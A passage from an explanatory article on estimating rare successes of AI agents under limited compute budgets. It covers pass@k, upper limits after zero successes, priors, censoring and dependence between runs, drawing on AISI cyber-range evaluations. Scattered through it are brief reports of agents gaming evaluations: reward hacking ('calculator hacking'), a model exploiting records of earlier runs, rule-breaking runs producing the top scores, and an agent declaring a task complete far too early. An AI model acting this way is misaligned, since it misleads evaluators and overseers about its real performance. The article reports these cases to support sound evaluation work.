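# Estimating rare successes of AI agents with a limited computing budget

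## What an agent evaluation measures and what it costs

An AI agent is a language model that uses tools to act. It runs commands, edits files or browses the web, reads the results and chooses its next step, often hundreds of times. Companies, researchers and government institutes measure what agents can do by setting them tasks and counting successes. On the hardest tasks, an agent may succeed only once in a hundred attempts, while each attempt costs dollars and uses tens of millions of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. Evaluators care about such a low success rate because anyone able to make a hundred attempts can expect about one success. Measuring it by simply repeating the task uses up a budget quickly.

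### The parts of an evaluation

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, runs evaluations of this kind. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) describes its procedure. One of AISI's benchmarks (fixed collections of tasks) contains 71 "capture-the-flag" tasks, in which the agent has to find and exploit a weakness in a computer system to retrieve a hidden piece of text, the flag. The agent attempts each task five separate times. Each attempt, called a run, lasts until the agent succeeds, gives up or reaches a limit.

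The model can act only through surrounding software, called the scaffold, which sends it instructions, carries out the commands it writes, returns the results and manages its memory. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so in long runs AISI's scaffold replaces older parts of the history with a summary written by the model. The token budget is the most text a run may use, including both what the model reads and what it writes. AISI set it at 50 million tokens for these tasks. A grader then decides whether the run succeeded. Here the grader is a program that checks for the flag, but in other evaluations it may be a set of software tests, a second language model or a person.

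Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* (2026) distinguishes the outcome of a run from the agent's own account of it. If the task is to book a flight, the outcome is whether a reservation exists in the database, regardless of what the agent reports. The guide also points out that an evaluation always tests a model and a scaffold together, so the score measures their combined performance.

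### Why identical runs end differently

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and the software then draws one. A setting called temperature controls how random the draw is. Output can vary between runs even at temperature 0, where the software always takes the most likely token and the model should in theory repeat itself exactly. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) reports 60,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 software-repair tasks, in which scores varied at least as much at temperature 0 as at the usual settings. Parallel processors and the batching of requests change the rounding in the model's arithmetic, and a tiny change can determine which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. Tools add further variation, for instance through timing.

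Every token becomes part of what the model reads next, so small differences between runs grow. Bjarnason and colleagues found that runs of the same agent on the same task often diverged within the first few percent of their tokens and then followed quite different strategies. An agent's score varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run, even when averaged over 500 tasks.

Scores on a single task vary much more from run to run. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, reports that one model's score on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679, although the evaluators reset the software to the same starting state before each run. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) ran six pairings of agent and model 52 times each on one machine-learning task. The typical standard deviation within a pairing (0.0107 on their accuracy measure) was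 larger than the full range of the six pairings' averages (0.0095).

### Success probability, and averages of it

The outcome of one run is a draw from a distribution, and the evaluation aims to estimate the success probability, p. This is the chance that one run of a fixed agent on a fixed task succeeds under a stated protocol, which includes the token budget and the grader. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) stress in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that p is fixed, though generally unknown; only the outcomes vary across repeated runs. The most direct estimate of p is the share of complete runs that succeed.

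AISI tests agents on cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for them to attack. In AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* (April 2026), an Anthropic model completed "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, in 3 of 10 runs, so the estimate of p is 0.3. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a newer version of the same model. The newer version is a different agent with its own p, but with ten runs of each, chance alone could account for a good part of the gap.

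Changing the budget also changes p. When AISI capped runs at 2.5 million tokens, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved five of the suite's six longest tasks on every run, but not the sixth. Without the cap, it solved all six on every run.

Most published scores are averages of p over a benchmark, and they are easy to overinterpret. Milletarì and Kundu imagine a population of two tasks. The first comes up three quarters of the time, and the agent succeeds on it with probability 0.2. The second comes up a quarter of the time, and the agent succeeds on it with probability 0.8. The population average is 0.75 × 0.2 + 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.35. A benchmark that contained each task once would have an average of 0.5, and extra runs would not bring that closer to 0.35.

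Even a benchmark drawn fairly from the population leaves uncertainty about the tasks it omits. In a simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs of each, Milletarì and Kundu put the standard error of the population estimate (the typical size of its error) at 0.073. Wrongly treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks would have given 0.025.

An average also hides how rare successes are spread across tasks. Suppose an agent averages 1% over a hundred tasks. It might solve one task every time and the others never, or it might have a 1% chance on each. Further attempts help only in the second case, where they can solve many more tasks.

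The usual measure of what further attempts achieve is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k independent runs succeeds. All k runs fail with probability (1 − p) multiplied by itself k times, so for a single task

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k

If p is 1%, pass@10 is about 10% and pass@100 is about 63%. Pass@100 is below 100% because some sets of 100 runs contain two or three successes and others contain none. The formula requires that runs don't influence one another. Anthropic found that this wasn't true in some of its internal tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage by reading records of earlier runs.

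Time-to-success, written T, is the number of tokens a run needs before it first succeeds, with T infinite for a run that would never succeed. It ties the success probability to the token budget B:

p(B) = Pr(T ≤ B)

Raising the budget never lowers this probability, provided the agent behaves the same way whatever its limit. McFadyen and colleagues record T for each successful run, so they can plot a budget curve, which shows the share of runs that have succeeded against tokens used.

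### The three parts of the cost

The bill for an evaluation is a simple product:

total cost = number of tasks × runs per task × average cost per run

*AgentAssay* (2026), a paper on routine testing of agents, gives the example of running 50 tasks 100 times each, at $5 to $15 a run. The total is $25,000 to $75,000, which a developer would have to pay again at every release.

For long cyber tasks, AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026) reports that a run with a 50-million-token limit cost around $10 on average and less than $60 at most. If that average held across all 71 capture-the-flag tasks, five runs of each would cost about $3,550. Even if every run cost $60, the total would be $21,300. A government institute can afford that, but five runs per task are too few to estimate a success rate of one in a hundred. A hundred runs per task would cost about $71,000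 at the average cost per run.

Suppose the evaluator has $10,000, enough for about 1,000 runs at the average price. The table shows some ways to spend it and the probability that each produces at least one success on a given task where p is 1%.

| Tasks | Runs per task | Chance of seeing a success on a task with p = 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 5 | 5% |
| 71 | 14 | 13% |
| 10 | 100 | 63% |
| 1 | 1,000 | more than 99.9% |

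With a fixed budget, an evaluator who tests more tasks can run each one fewer times. A lower token limit allows more runs on the same budget, but it also changes what the evaluation measures. AISI found that its agents solved about 8% of its tasks only when it raised the limit from 10 million to 50 million tokens. On those tasks, additional runs at the 10 million limit would only give a more precise estimate of a probability close to zero.

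The cost per run also varies. *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026) reports that the most expensive runs on a coding problem generally cost about twice as much as the cheapest runs on the same problem. Costs can vary far more between scaffolds. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka estimated that one job on one model cost $0.08 a run through one scaffold and $1.86 through another, mostly because of how much previously read text the provider could reuse at a discount. Harder tasks also cost more. The security company Irregular, which ran parallel tests with AISI, paid under $1 a run on easy challenges and nearly $100 on a few of the hardest. Rare successes are likely to occur on those hard tasks, where each additional run costs the most.

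### Why a small probability can matter

For many purposes, a 1% success rate amounts to failure. A business needs a customer-facing agent to work every time, and according to Anthropic's guide, even an agent that succeeds in 75% of runs has only a 42% chance of succeeding three times in a row.

Things look different to someone who can try again and can tell when an attempt has worked. That person needs one success. In the data of Bjarnason and colleagues, one coding agent solved 34.4% of tasks on a single try and 52.9% within five tries. At p = 1%, three hundred runs give a 95% chance of at least one success, and at AISI's average price they cost about $3,000. Plenty of attackers could afford that. (The total cost of all runs divided by the number of successes, the cost per success, would average $1,000.)

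A pass@k figure is a good guide to real attacks only if a failed attempt has no consequences beyond the price of the run. AISI notes that its simulated networks have no active defenders and no penalty for actions that would set off an alarm. On a defended network, a failed first attempt may alert the defenders, which would change p for the second attempt and probably lower it. A pass@k figure from the laboratory is therefore likely too high for such attacks. It is a better guide where someone can practise in private, for example on their own copy of the target software.

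Large-scale use makes rare outcomes more likely to occur, just as deliberate retrying does. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that evaluation sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed models process billions a day. If a harmful response occurs once in a million queries, a test with 1,000 queries has a 0.1% chance of showing it, but a service that handles a billion queries a day would produce it about a thousand times daily. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) covers even smaller probabilities, down to one in a billion, for which naive sampling is infeasible. Both papers study single responses rather than long agent runs, but the same arithmetic applies to both.

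An estimate from a large sample can still be wrong. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) replayed past ChatGPT conversations with an unreleased OpenAI model to predict how often it would misbehave. Most of their forecasts fell within a factor of two to five of the rate after release. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", a form of reward hacking (scoring well in training through a shortcut). They predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses and later measured 35.2. They attribute the error mainly to differences between the simulated environment and the real one, which a larger sample would not have removed.

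### How a possible success goes unseen

An agent may be capable of a task but never succeed at it in an evaluation, sometimes because the evaluation has too few runs. Five runs will all fail 77% of the time if the probability of success, p, is 5%, and 95% of the time if p is 1%. Confidence limits show how large p could still be after such a result, and more runs narrow them.

Running an agent more times does not reveal successes that need more tokens than the limit allows. When the limit stops a run in progress, the evaluator learns only that the agent had not succeeded yet, which statisticians call a censored observation. AISI's *More compute, more capability* (2026) reports that no model completed "The Last Ones" with a budget below 30 million tokens. With a limit of 10 million, a thousand runs would presumably all have failed, and the evaluator would have estimated a success rate of zero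 with high confidence. AISI argues that if the share of successful runs is still rising at the limit, the score is a lower bound on what the agent can do.

Scoring can also miss real successes. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 at first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a benchmark in which agents reproduce the results of published research. An Anthropic researcher then found that the grader rejected "96.12" where it expected "96.124991…", that some task descriptions were ambiguous, and that some results varied by chance and couldn't be reproduced exactly. With repairs and a less restrictive scaffold, the score rose to 95%. Anthropic doesn't say how much of the gain came from fixing the grader alone. According to its guide, when a strong model fails every one of many runs, the cause is more often a broken task than an incapable agent.

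Graders also pass some failed runs, and these errors distort the estimate more when successes are rare. If p is 1% and a grader wrongly passes one failed run in a hundred, the measured rate is about 2%, and about half of the apparent successes are false. In the deepest of the experiments by Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka, only 10 of 312 runs broke the task's rules on the use of data, but those ten included the seven highest scores. When there are only a few apparent successes, an evaluator can at least read them all.

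## What zero or few successes can show

Direct sampling, or naive Monte Carlo, estimates p as the share of n runs that succeed. The estimate is unbiased, which means that estimates from many repeated evaluations would average p. But individual estimates scatter around p, and when successes are rare, the scatter is large compared with p.

### The precision of direct sampling

Score each run 1 for a success and 0 for a failure, so that the average score is p. A success then lies 1 − p above the average, and a failure lies p below it. Weighting the squared distances by how often they occur gives the variance of a single run:

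p × (1 − p)² + (1 − p) × p² = p(1 − p)

The variances of independent runs add up, so the number of successes in n runs has a variance of np(1 − p). Dividing that number by n to get a success rate divides its variance by n²:

variance of the estimate = p(1 − p)/n

The standard error is the square root of this. At p = 1% and n = 100 it is about one percentage point, as large as p itself. For a rare success, the more useful figure is the standard error as a share of p:

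relative standard error = √((1 − p)/(np))

When p = 1%, a relative standard error of 10% requires n = 0.99/(0.01 × 0.1²) = 9,900 runs. At $10 a run, that costs $99,000 for one task, though rougher estimates cost much less.

| Relative standard error at p = 1% | Runs | Expected successes | Cost at $10 a run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99 | 1 | $990 |
| 50% | 396 | 4 | $3,960 |
| 20% | 2,475 | 25 | $24,750 |
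| 10% | 9,900 | 99 | $99,000 |

The relative error of an estimated success rate is roughly one divided by the square root of the number of successes. An evaluator who wants a relative error of 10% therefore needs about a hundred successes, which takes more runs when successes are rarer.

Ten dollars per run is also low for the hardest current tests. In December 2026 AISI published results from Zero Energy, a simulated company network with strong defences and no planted route for an attacker. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the median run of OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. At that price, 9,900 runs would cost about $1.7 million.

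### When every run fails

Few evaluators run a hard task even 99 times. AISI typically runs one five or ten times, so an agent that rarely succeeds will most likely fail every time. If the agent succeeds with probability p on each run, the probability that all n runs fail is (1 − p)^n.

| Success probability p | 5 runs | 10 runs | 100 runs | 300 runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 99.5% | 99% | 90% | 74% |
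| 1% | 95% | 90% | 37% | 5% |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 0.6% | almost 0 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | almost 0 | almost 0 |
| 30% | 17% | 3% | almost 0 | almost 0 |

The standard error is misleading when every run fails. Evaluators don't know the true success rate p, so they put the observed rate into the formula, and an observed rate of zero gives a standard error of zero. Milletarì and Kundu warn that this does not establish that p is zero. They compare two versions of a model on Thinkingbox, the benchmark of 507 business tasks from *One Success Isn't Reliability* (2026), with 20 runs of each task. On 35 of the tasks, both versions failed every run. The standard error for each of those tasks is zero, although an agent with a 10% chance of success would fail 20 times in a row 12% of the time.

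A better approach is to ask how large p could be before an unbroken series of failures became implausible. If "implausible" means a probability below 5%, the answer is the value of p at which (1 − p)^n = 0.05:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

Carter and Woolson (2004), in *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies*, derive this limit for small medical trials in which no patient has a given side effect. After five runs with no success, the upper limit on the success probability is 1 − 0.05^(1/5), or about 45%. It falls to about 26% after ten such runs and 3% after a hundred.

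A 95% upper limit is calculated by a procedure that sets the limit below p in at most 5% of evaluations, whatever p is. This does not mean that p has a 95% chance of lying below the limit from a particular evaluation. Calculating that chance would require a prior distribution for p.

For large n, the upper limit is about 3/n, a shortcut called the "rule of three". Taking logarithms of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3, and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. The rule gives 3% for a hundred failures, but its limits of 30% for ten failures and 60% for five are too high. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends it for samples above 30. Drug regulators rely on the rule for side effects that nobody observed in a trial, and *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* traces it in the medical literature to 1975.

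Carter and Woolson also use the formula to plan a study. In their example, up to 31% of patients on a cancer drug suffer hearing loss, and investigators want to know whether an added treatment lowers that rate. If seven patients take it and none loses hearing, the investigators can conclude with 90% confidence that the rate is below 31%. An evaluator who wants to rule out a success probability above 1% with 95% confidence needs 299 runs, all of them failures. Measuring a probability of 1% precisely takes 9,900 runs, so an evaluator who only needs to know whether p is below some threshold should plan just enough runs to set an upper limit.

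A limit on the success probability is hard to interpret without the number of runs. Help Net Security reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on Zero Energy every time. If it failed five times, its success probability could still be up to 45%, and if it failed twelve times, up to 22%. The same formula gives a lower limit when every run succeeds. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra solved the network in all 12 attempts, and the formula puts its success probability at 78% or more.

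Pooling several tasks gives a tighter limit, but only on their average success rate. In *GVGAI-LLM* (2025), a benchmark of simple video games, every model lost all 25 episodes of the game BoulderDash, five on each of five levels. The paper gives a 95% interval of 0 to 13%. A model could have a 40% chance of winning on one level and no chance on the others, which would average 8%, well inside the interval.

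The most extreme case is one run per task. In a joint assessment by the British institute and its US counterpart (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026), the Chinese model Kimi K3 attempted exploits for 41 flaws in a browser's JavaScript engine. It never ran code of its own choosing on the target. If each flaw had one attempt, the upper limit on its average success rate across the flaws is 7%, but the limit for any single flaw is 95%.

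A zero also belongs to one version of an agent. In April 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview could not complete "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated attack on industrial equipment. A month later AISI reported that a newer version had completed it in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI had cautioned in April that the model got stuck in the ordinary office-network part of the simulation, so its failure said little about its skill with industrial systems. (Counting successes at separate milestones can show where runs fail.)

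### How much the prior decides

Bayesian estimation gives a usable estimate of p even after zero successes. The evaluator starts with a prior, a distribution that describes which values of p seem plausible before any run, and updates it with the results. The beta distribution, written Beta(a, b), is a convenient family of priors with mean a/(a + b). After n failures and no successes, the prior becomes Beta(a, b + n), whose mean, a/(a + b + n), is never exactly zero.

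The choice of a and b matters a lot when runs are few. The table compares the exact limit with the value that p has a 95% probability of falling below under each of three priors. The uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), gives equal weight to all values of p. Jeffreys' prior, Beta(½, ½), is a common default that puts more weight near 0 and 1. The sceptical prior, Beta(1, 99), has a mean of 1%.

| Result | Exact limit | Uniform prior | Jeffreys' prior | Sceptical prior |
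|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 of 5 | 45% | 39% | 31% | 2.8% |
| 0 of 10 | 26% | 24% | 17% | 2.7% |
| 0 of 100 | 3.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% | 1.5% |

Under the sceptical prior, the 95% value is already 3.0% before any run, and ten failures lower it only to 2.7%. This prior is what the uniform prior would become after 98 failures, so using it amounts to adding 98 imaginary failures to the ten real ones. The average estimates after ten failures differ just as widely, at 8.3% with the uniform prior, 4.5% with Jeffreys' and 0.9% with the sceptical one.

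*Estimating Relative Risk When Observing Zero Events* found the same pattern for clinical trials, where the choice of method affected the intervals in small samples but made little difference in large ones. A sceptical prior may be reasonable if the same agent has rarely solved similar tasks. But after five or ten runs, the Bayesian figure mostly reflects the prior, so evaluators should report the exact limit next to it.

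### The first success

Kimi K3 also attempted "The Last Ones", the 32-step network attack, and completed it in one of ten attempts. UK AISI / CAISI concluded that the model can attack small, weakly defended networks on its own. One real success is enough for that conclusion, because it shows that p is above zero. How often the model would succeed is much less certain. The estimate is 10%, with an exact 95% interval from 0.3% to 45%.

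Ten runs of each model can reveal large differences in success rate but not moderate ones. The strongest model in the comparison completed the attack in 7 of 10 attempts. If it and Kimi K3 had the same success probability, a gap at least as large as the one observed would arise only about 2% of the time (by Fisher's exact test). GPT-5.5 completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts. If it and Kimi K3 had the same success probability, a gap at least as large as theirs would arise 58% of the time.

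A first success changes the estimate more than the range of plausible values. *First time seeing a rare event* calculates this range using Jeffreys' prior. If the only success in N runs comes on the last one, the 95% interval is roughly 0.1/N to 4.7/N. For N = 100, the success raises the estimate from zero to 1%. The interval is then 0.1% to 4.7%, compared with an upper limit of about 3% before the success.

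Evaluators should not stop at the first success and report one divided by the number of runs. If p is 1%, these estimates average nearly five times the true value, because a lucky success on the second run gives an estimate of 50%. Fixing the number of runs in advance avoids the problem.

### Eighty-three tasks with no success in eight runs

If an agent succeeds for the first time after a change, the change is not necessarily the cause, even if every earlier run failed. *Contain, Conform, Compare (Extended Version)* (Nguyen, 2026) documents a case in which crediting the change would have been a mistake. The agent repaired bugs in public Python software using Gemma 4 E4B, a model small enough to complete about 250 runs an hour on one graphics card. Nguyen ran the unchanged agent, the baseline, eight times on each of 128 tasks. It solved 10 tasks every time, 35 some of the time and 83 never.

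Two modified versions of the agent, the candidates, then each attempted each of the same tasks four times. On the 83 tasks that the baseline had never solved, they succeeded in 10 of 664 runs, solving 7 tasks at least once. The other 76 remained unsolved after all 16 runs per task.

Nguyen does not credit the candidates with those seven tasks. A task that the baseline solves once in ten runs on average has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of going unsolved in eight. Some of the 83 tasks were probably of this kind, and further runs of any version would have solved a few of them. If 25 of the 128 tasks had a success probability of 10%, about 11 of them would show no success in the first eight runs. Running the same agent eight more times on those 11 would produce about 9 successes, spread over about 6 tasks, which is close to the seven observed. Giving the unchanged baseline another eight runs on the 83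 tasks would test this explanation directly and take under three hours.

The rule of three also requires an evaluator to choose the tasks before seeing the results. The baseline failed in all 664 of its runs on these tasks, which seems to limit its average success rate there to 0.45%, while the candidates succeeded in 1.5% of their runs. But the limit does not hold here, because Nguyen grouped these tasks together on the basis of the baseline's failures, and the group therefore included every task on which the baseline had failed only by bad luck.

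This agent may still be unable to solve most of the 83 tasks. Across all of Nguyen's experiments on the same machine, 59% of 263 tasks remained unsolved after 6 to 31 runs each. The time limit stopped only 0.4% of the failed runs, while 93% ended with the agent submitting a repair that did not pass the tests.

### When more runs help and when only more tasks do

Nguyen's tasks differed greatly from one another, while repeated runs of the same task mostly gave the same result. A benchmark average is subject to both kinds of variation. Milletarì and Kundu separate them for an evaluation with M tasks, drawn at random from a larger population, and N runs of each:

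variance of the average = τ²/M + E[p(1 − p)]/(MN)

Here τ² is the variance of the true success probabilities across the population, and E[p(1 − p)] is the average variance of a single run. If the tasks are held fixed, the success rate on each task has a variance of p(1 − p)/N, and averaging over M tasks divides this by M, which gives the term on the right. The other term, τ²/M, is there because the average would still depend on which M tasks were in the benchmark even if the evaluator knew every p exactly.

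Running each task more times reduces only the error from run-to-run noise. In Milletarì and Kundu's simulation of 20 tasks with 20 runs each, the total standard error was 0.073, but run-to-run noise alone would have produced only 0.020. Even with unlimited runs of the same 20 tasks, a standard error of about 0.071 would remain. Splitting the same 400 runs across 40 tasks, with 10 runs each, would reduce the total standard error to about 0.054.

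If an agent has the same success probability on every task, τ² is zero and only the total number of runs matters. If it solves each task either always or never, only new tasks improve the estimate, because repeating a task gives the same result.

Whether more runs or more tasks are needed therefore depends on the question. To estimate the success probability on one task, such as an attack on a particular network, an evaluator needs more runs of that task. More runs also help to measure an agent's score on a fixed benchmark, because the choice of tasks then adds no uncertainty. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka cite a calculation by Bjarnason and colleagues that detecting a gain of two percentage points on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified takes about 9 runs, and detecting a gain of one point takes about 36. A claim about tasks outside the benchmark needs more tasks, and these must resemble the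 ones the claim is about.

One of Nguyen's candidates succeeded in 118 of 512 runs, against 97 for the baseline, a gain of 4.1 percentage points. The gain was 2.9 standard deviations of the run-to-run noise on the same tasks, so the two versions very probably differ on those tasks. But the tasks came from only 19 software projects, and tasks from one project tend to succeed or fail together. Nguyen's main test treated each project as a unit, to see whether the gain would carry over to other projects. The p-value (the probability of a gain at least this large if the change had no effect) was 0.04, too high to meet the 0.025 threshold Nguyen had set beforehand.

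### Runs that are not independent

The formulas for direct sampling and for zero successes assume that each run succeeds with probability p, regardless of how the other runs turn out. This assumption can fail when runs share a server, a session or a copy of the environment. Suppose that one session in ten has a fault, such as a broken tool, that makes every run in it fail. A hundred runs in a single session will all fail at least 10% of the time, even if the agent would normally succeed in half of its runs. The formula still gives an upper limit of 3%, but the evaluator could not justify any 95% limit. Ten runs in each of ten sessions would largely solve the problem, because it is extremely unlikely that all ten sessions would be faulty. The limit would then be 3.3%.

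System errors affect some published success rates. *One Success Isn't Reliability* counts failed calls to the model and other system errors as unsuccessful trials, so an outage would look like a cluster of failures by the agent. Nguyen's experiment of 4,620 runs crashed three times, but Nguyen repeated the 24 interrupted runs instead.

Weaker dependence also widens the uncertainty. Statisticians measure it with the intraclass correlation, the share of the total variance that comes from differences between groups of runs. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) uses this measure to separate real differences between agent configurations from run-to-run noise. If the groups are sessions of m runs each and the correlation is r, the variance of the estimated success rate grows by a factor of

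1 + (m − 1)r

For 100 runs in one session with a correlation of only 0.05, the factor is about 6, so those runs give about as much information as 17 independent ones.

A shared flaw can also make an agent look better than it is. On Zero Energy, a misconfigured router let the models reach protected services without first breaking into the outer machines, according to Help Net Security. The 12 successes in 12 attempts are strong evidence of how the model performs on the network as AISI built it, but further runs on that network could not show how it would do with the router set up correctly.

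## Successes hidden by token and time limits

Direct sampling counts every run as a success or a failure. Many evaluators count a run that reaches its token limit as a failure, even though the agent was still working and might have succeeded later. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) capped the cost of each run in a test of security agents, usually at $2.10, and scored every run that went over the cap as failed. This correctly measures how often an agent succeeds within the cap, but it may understate how often the agent would succeed with a higher one.

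*Right, Wrong, or Unfinished* (Jiang, Fang and Yu, 2026) compares three responses from one small model to the same maths question, with a limit of 4,096 tokens. The model had no tools and had to find the smallest odd prime factor of 2019⁸ + 1. The first response reached the correct answer, 97, after 1,478 tokens. The second made an arithmetic error and gave 353 after 3,032 tokens. The third was testing small primes one at a time and had got to 43 when it reached the limit. More tokens might well have allowed the third response to reach 97, but they could not have helped the second, which had already given its answer.

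Leaving stopped runs out of the count doesn't solve the problem. Among these three responses, the accuracy of the finished ones is 100% with a limit of 2,000 tokens and 50% with a limit of 4,000, even though the higher limit makes no response worse.

### Building a budget curve

Let F(t) be the probability that a run succeeds within a budget of t tokens. F(t) starts at zero, never falls, and levels off at the share of runs that would ever succeed. A confidence limit applies to F(t) at only one value of t, so a hundred runs stopped at 10 million tokens put no upper limit on F(50 million).

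Estimating the curve is simple when all runs have the same limit. Suppose an evaluator runs an agent five times on one task, with a limit of 50 million tokens. One run succeeds after 8 million tokens, another succeeds after 30 million, and the other three reach the limit without succeeding. The estimated curve is zero up to 8 million tokens, 20% from there to 30 million, and 40% from 30 million to 50 million, beyond which the runs provide no estimate.

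The same five runs also provide estimates of the success rate at every lower limit. With a limit of 10 million tokens, the evaluator would have seen one success in five. Kassianik and colleagues used this kind of replay to find out how an agent would have scored with a cap of $0.80 instead of $2.10.

A replay is accurate only if the agent would have behaved the same way under the lower limit. In that study the agents did not know their budgets, so they could not adapt to them. *Agent in a Bottle* (2026) tested whether agents can build cheap tools that replace a language model on large workloads, and some agents did badly because they tracked their 5-million-token budget poorly. An agent that knows its limit may hurry, save tokens or submit an early answer, and a replay of its longer runs would not show this.

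### Combining runs with different limits

Long runs use a lot of compute, so an evaluator may have only a few of them alongside many short ones. Suppose the evaluator adds ten runs of the same task with a limit of 10 million tokens. One succeeds after 4 million tokens, and the limit stops the other nine. Including the five earlier runs, that makes three successes in 15 runs, or 20%. This estimate of F(50 million) is too low because the nine stopped runs had no chance to succeed after 10 million tokens.

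The Kaplan–Meier method, from medical statistics, uses the data from each run for as long as it lasted. Each time a run succeeds, the method divides the number of successes at that moment by the number of runs that were still going just before it.

| Tokens used | Runs still going | Successes | Share of them that continue without success | Share of all runs without success so far | Estimate of F |
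|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 million | 15 | 1 | 14/15 | 93.3% | 6.7% |
| 8 million | 14 | 1 | 13/14 | 86.7% | 13.3% |
| 30 million | 4 | 1 | 3/4 | 65% | 35% |

Between 8 million and 30 million tokens, the lower limit stops nine of the 13 remaining runs, leaving four. This does not change the estimate, which is calculated as if the nine would have succeeded at the same rate as the other four. The estimated share of runs without a success by 50 million tokens is 14/15 × 13/14 × 3/4 = 65%, so the estimate of F(50 million) is 35%.

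*Helpful to a Fault* (2026) applies the method to the number of attack strategies a tester tries before an agent first gives in to a harmful request. With d successes among n runs still going, the general formula is

F(t) = 1 − the product of (1 − d/n) over every success up to t

The paper also gives a formula for the uncertainty, which in the example produces a 95% interval for F(50 million) of about 10% to 82%. The standard error is about 20 percentage points, compared with 22 for the five long runs alone, so the ten short runs barely improved the estimate. Thousands more short runs would still leave the standard error near 19 points, because the part of the estimate beyond 10 million tokens depends on four runs. An evaluator who suspects that successes come late needs more long runs.

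The same table can be used to forecast token use. If a run ends only by succeeding or reaching the limit, the average number of tokens it will use is the area, up to the limit, under the curve showing the fraction of runs that have not yet succeeded. Here that is about 40 million tokens for a limit of 50 million. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) reports this area, in steps instead of tokens, for agents that could end an episode at any time by making a claim. It treats episodes that reached the 20-step limit as censored.

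### When the limit depends on how the run is going

The Kaplan–Meier method assumes that the stopped runs had the same prospects as the ones that continued. This holds if the evaluator sets the limits in advance or at random, but not if someone watches the runs and stops the ones that look hopeless.

Suppose that 20 of 100 runs succeed within 10 million tokens. Of the remaining 80, 40 are making progress and each have a 50% chance of succeeding by 50 million. The other 40 are stuck and will never succeed, so the true value of F(50 million) is 40%. Now suppose the evaluator stops the 40 stuck runs to save money, and 20 of the 40 others succeed. The method applies their 50% success rate to all 80 runs, which gives an estimate of 60%. Counting the stopped runs as failures would give the correct 40% here, but only because the evaluator correctly identified every stuck run.

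Pooling different tasks can cause the same error. If an evaluator gives hard tasks a higher limit, only runs on hard tasks will still be going at 30 million tokens, and these are a poor guide to how runs on easy tasks would have continued. The evaluator can avoid this by using a separate curve for each task, or for each group of tasks with the same limit.

Time limits need particular care because a run may be slow for different reasons. The model provider's servers may be busy, which has little to do with the run's chance of success. Or the agent may have started a long computation, which could mean it is close to a solution or badly lost. McFadyen and colleagues allowed 90 minutes for each call to the model and repeated any run that exceeded this limit, so that they did not record slow responses as failures.

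### Runs that give up

An agent may also stop on its own, by giving up or submitting a wrong answer. If the protocol ends the run at that point, a higher token limit would not have changed the outcome, so the evaluator should count the run as a failure rather than as censored.

Suppose ten runs have a limit of 50 million tokens. Two succeed early, four then give up, and of the other four, one succeeds later and three reach the limit. Three of the ten runs succeeded, so F(50 million) is 30%. Treating the four that gave up as censored would give 1 − 8/10 × 3/4 = 40%. That would be right only if those four had been as likely to succeed as the runs that carried on, but agents that give up have probably run into more trouble.

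When some runs give up and the limits also differ, statisticians use a competing-risks calculation. Jiang and colleagues build theirs on three states, in which a response is correct, incorrect or unfinished. At each token count where a run succeeds, the probability of success grows by

share of runs still working × (successes ÷ number of runs still working)

The "share still working" falls both when runs succeed and when they give up. In the example, the two early successes contribute 20%. After the four agents give up, 40% of the runs are still working. A quarter of those succeed, which adds 10%, for the correct total of 30%.

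This separation also shows whether a higher limit is likely to help. Jiang and colleagues collected ten responses from each of ten model set-ups to 2,787 maths questions. The weaker models mostly failed by giving wrong answers. Several of the stronger ones mostly failed by running out of tokens, so a higher limit could have helped them more. (The most accurate model was an exception, with short responses that rarely reached the limit.)

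In *Agent in a Bottle*, 39 of 60 runs ended because the agent declared the task complete. One agent concluded that its workload contained 49 items when it contained millions, so it delivered 49 answers and stopped with nearly 4.95 million of its 5 million tokens unused. Some of the runs that had hit the limit improved substantially when the researchers let them continue, but most of the 60 still fell short of what the underlying model could do by answering directly.

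### What AISI found with higher limits

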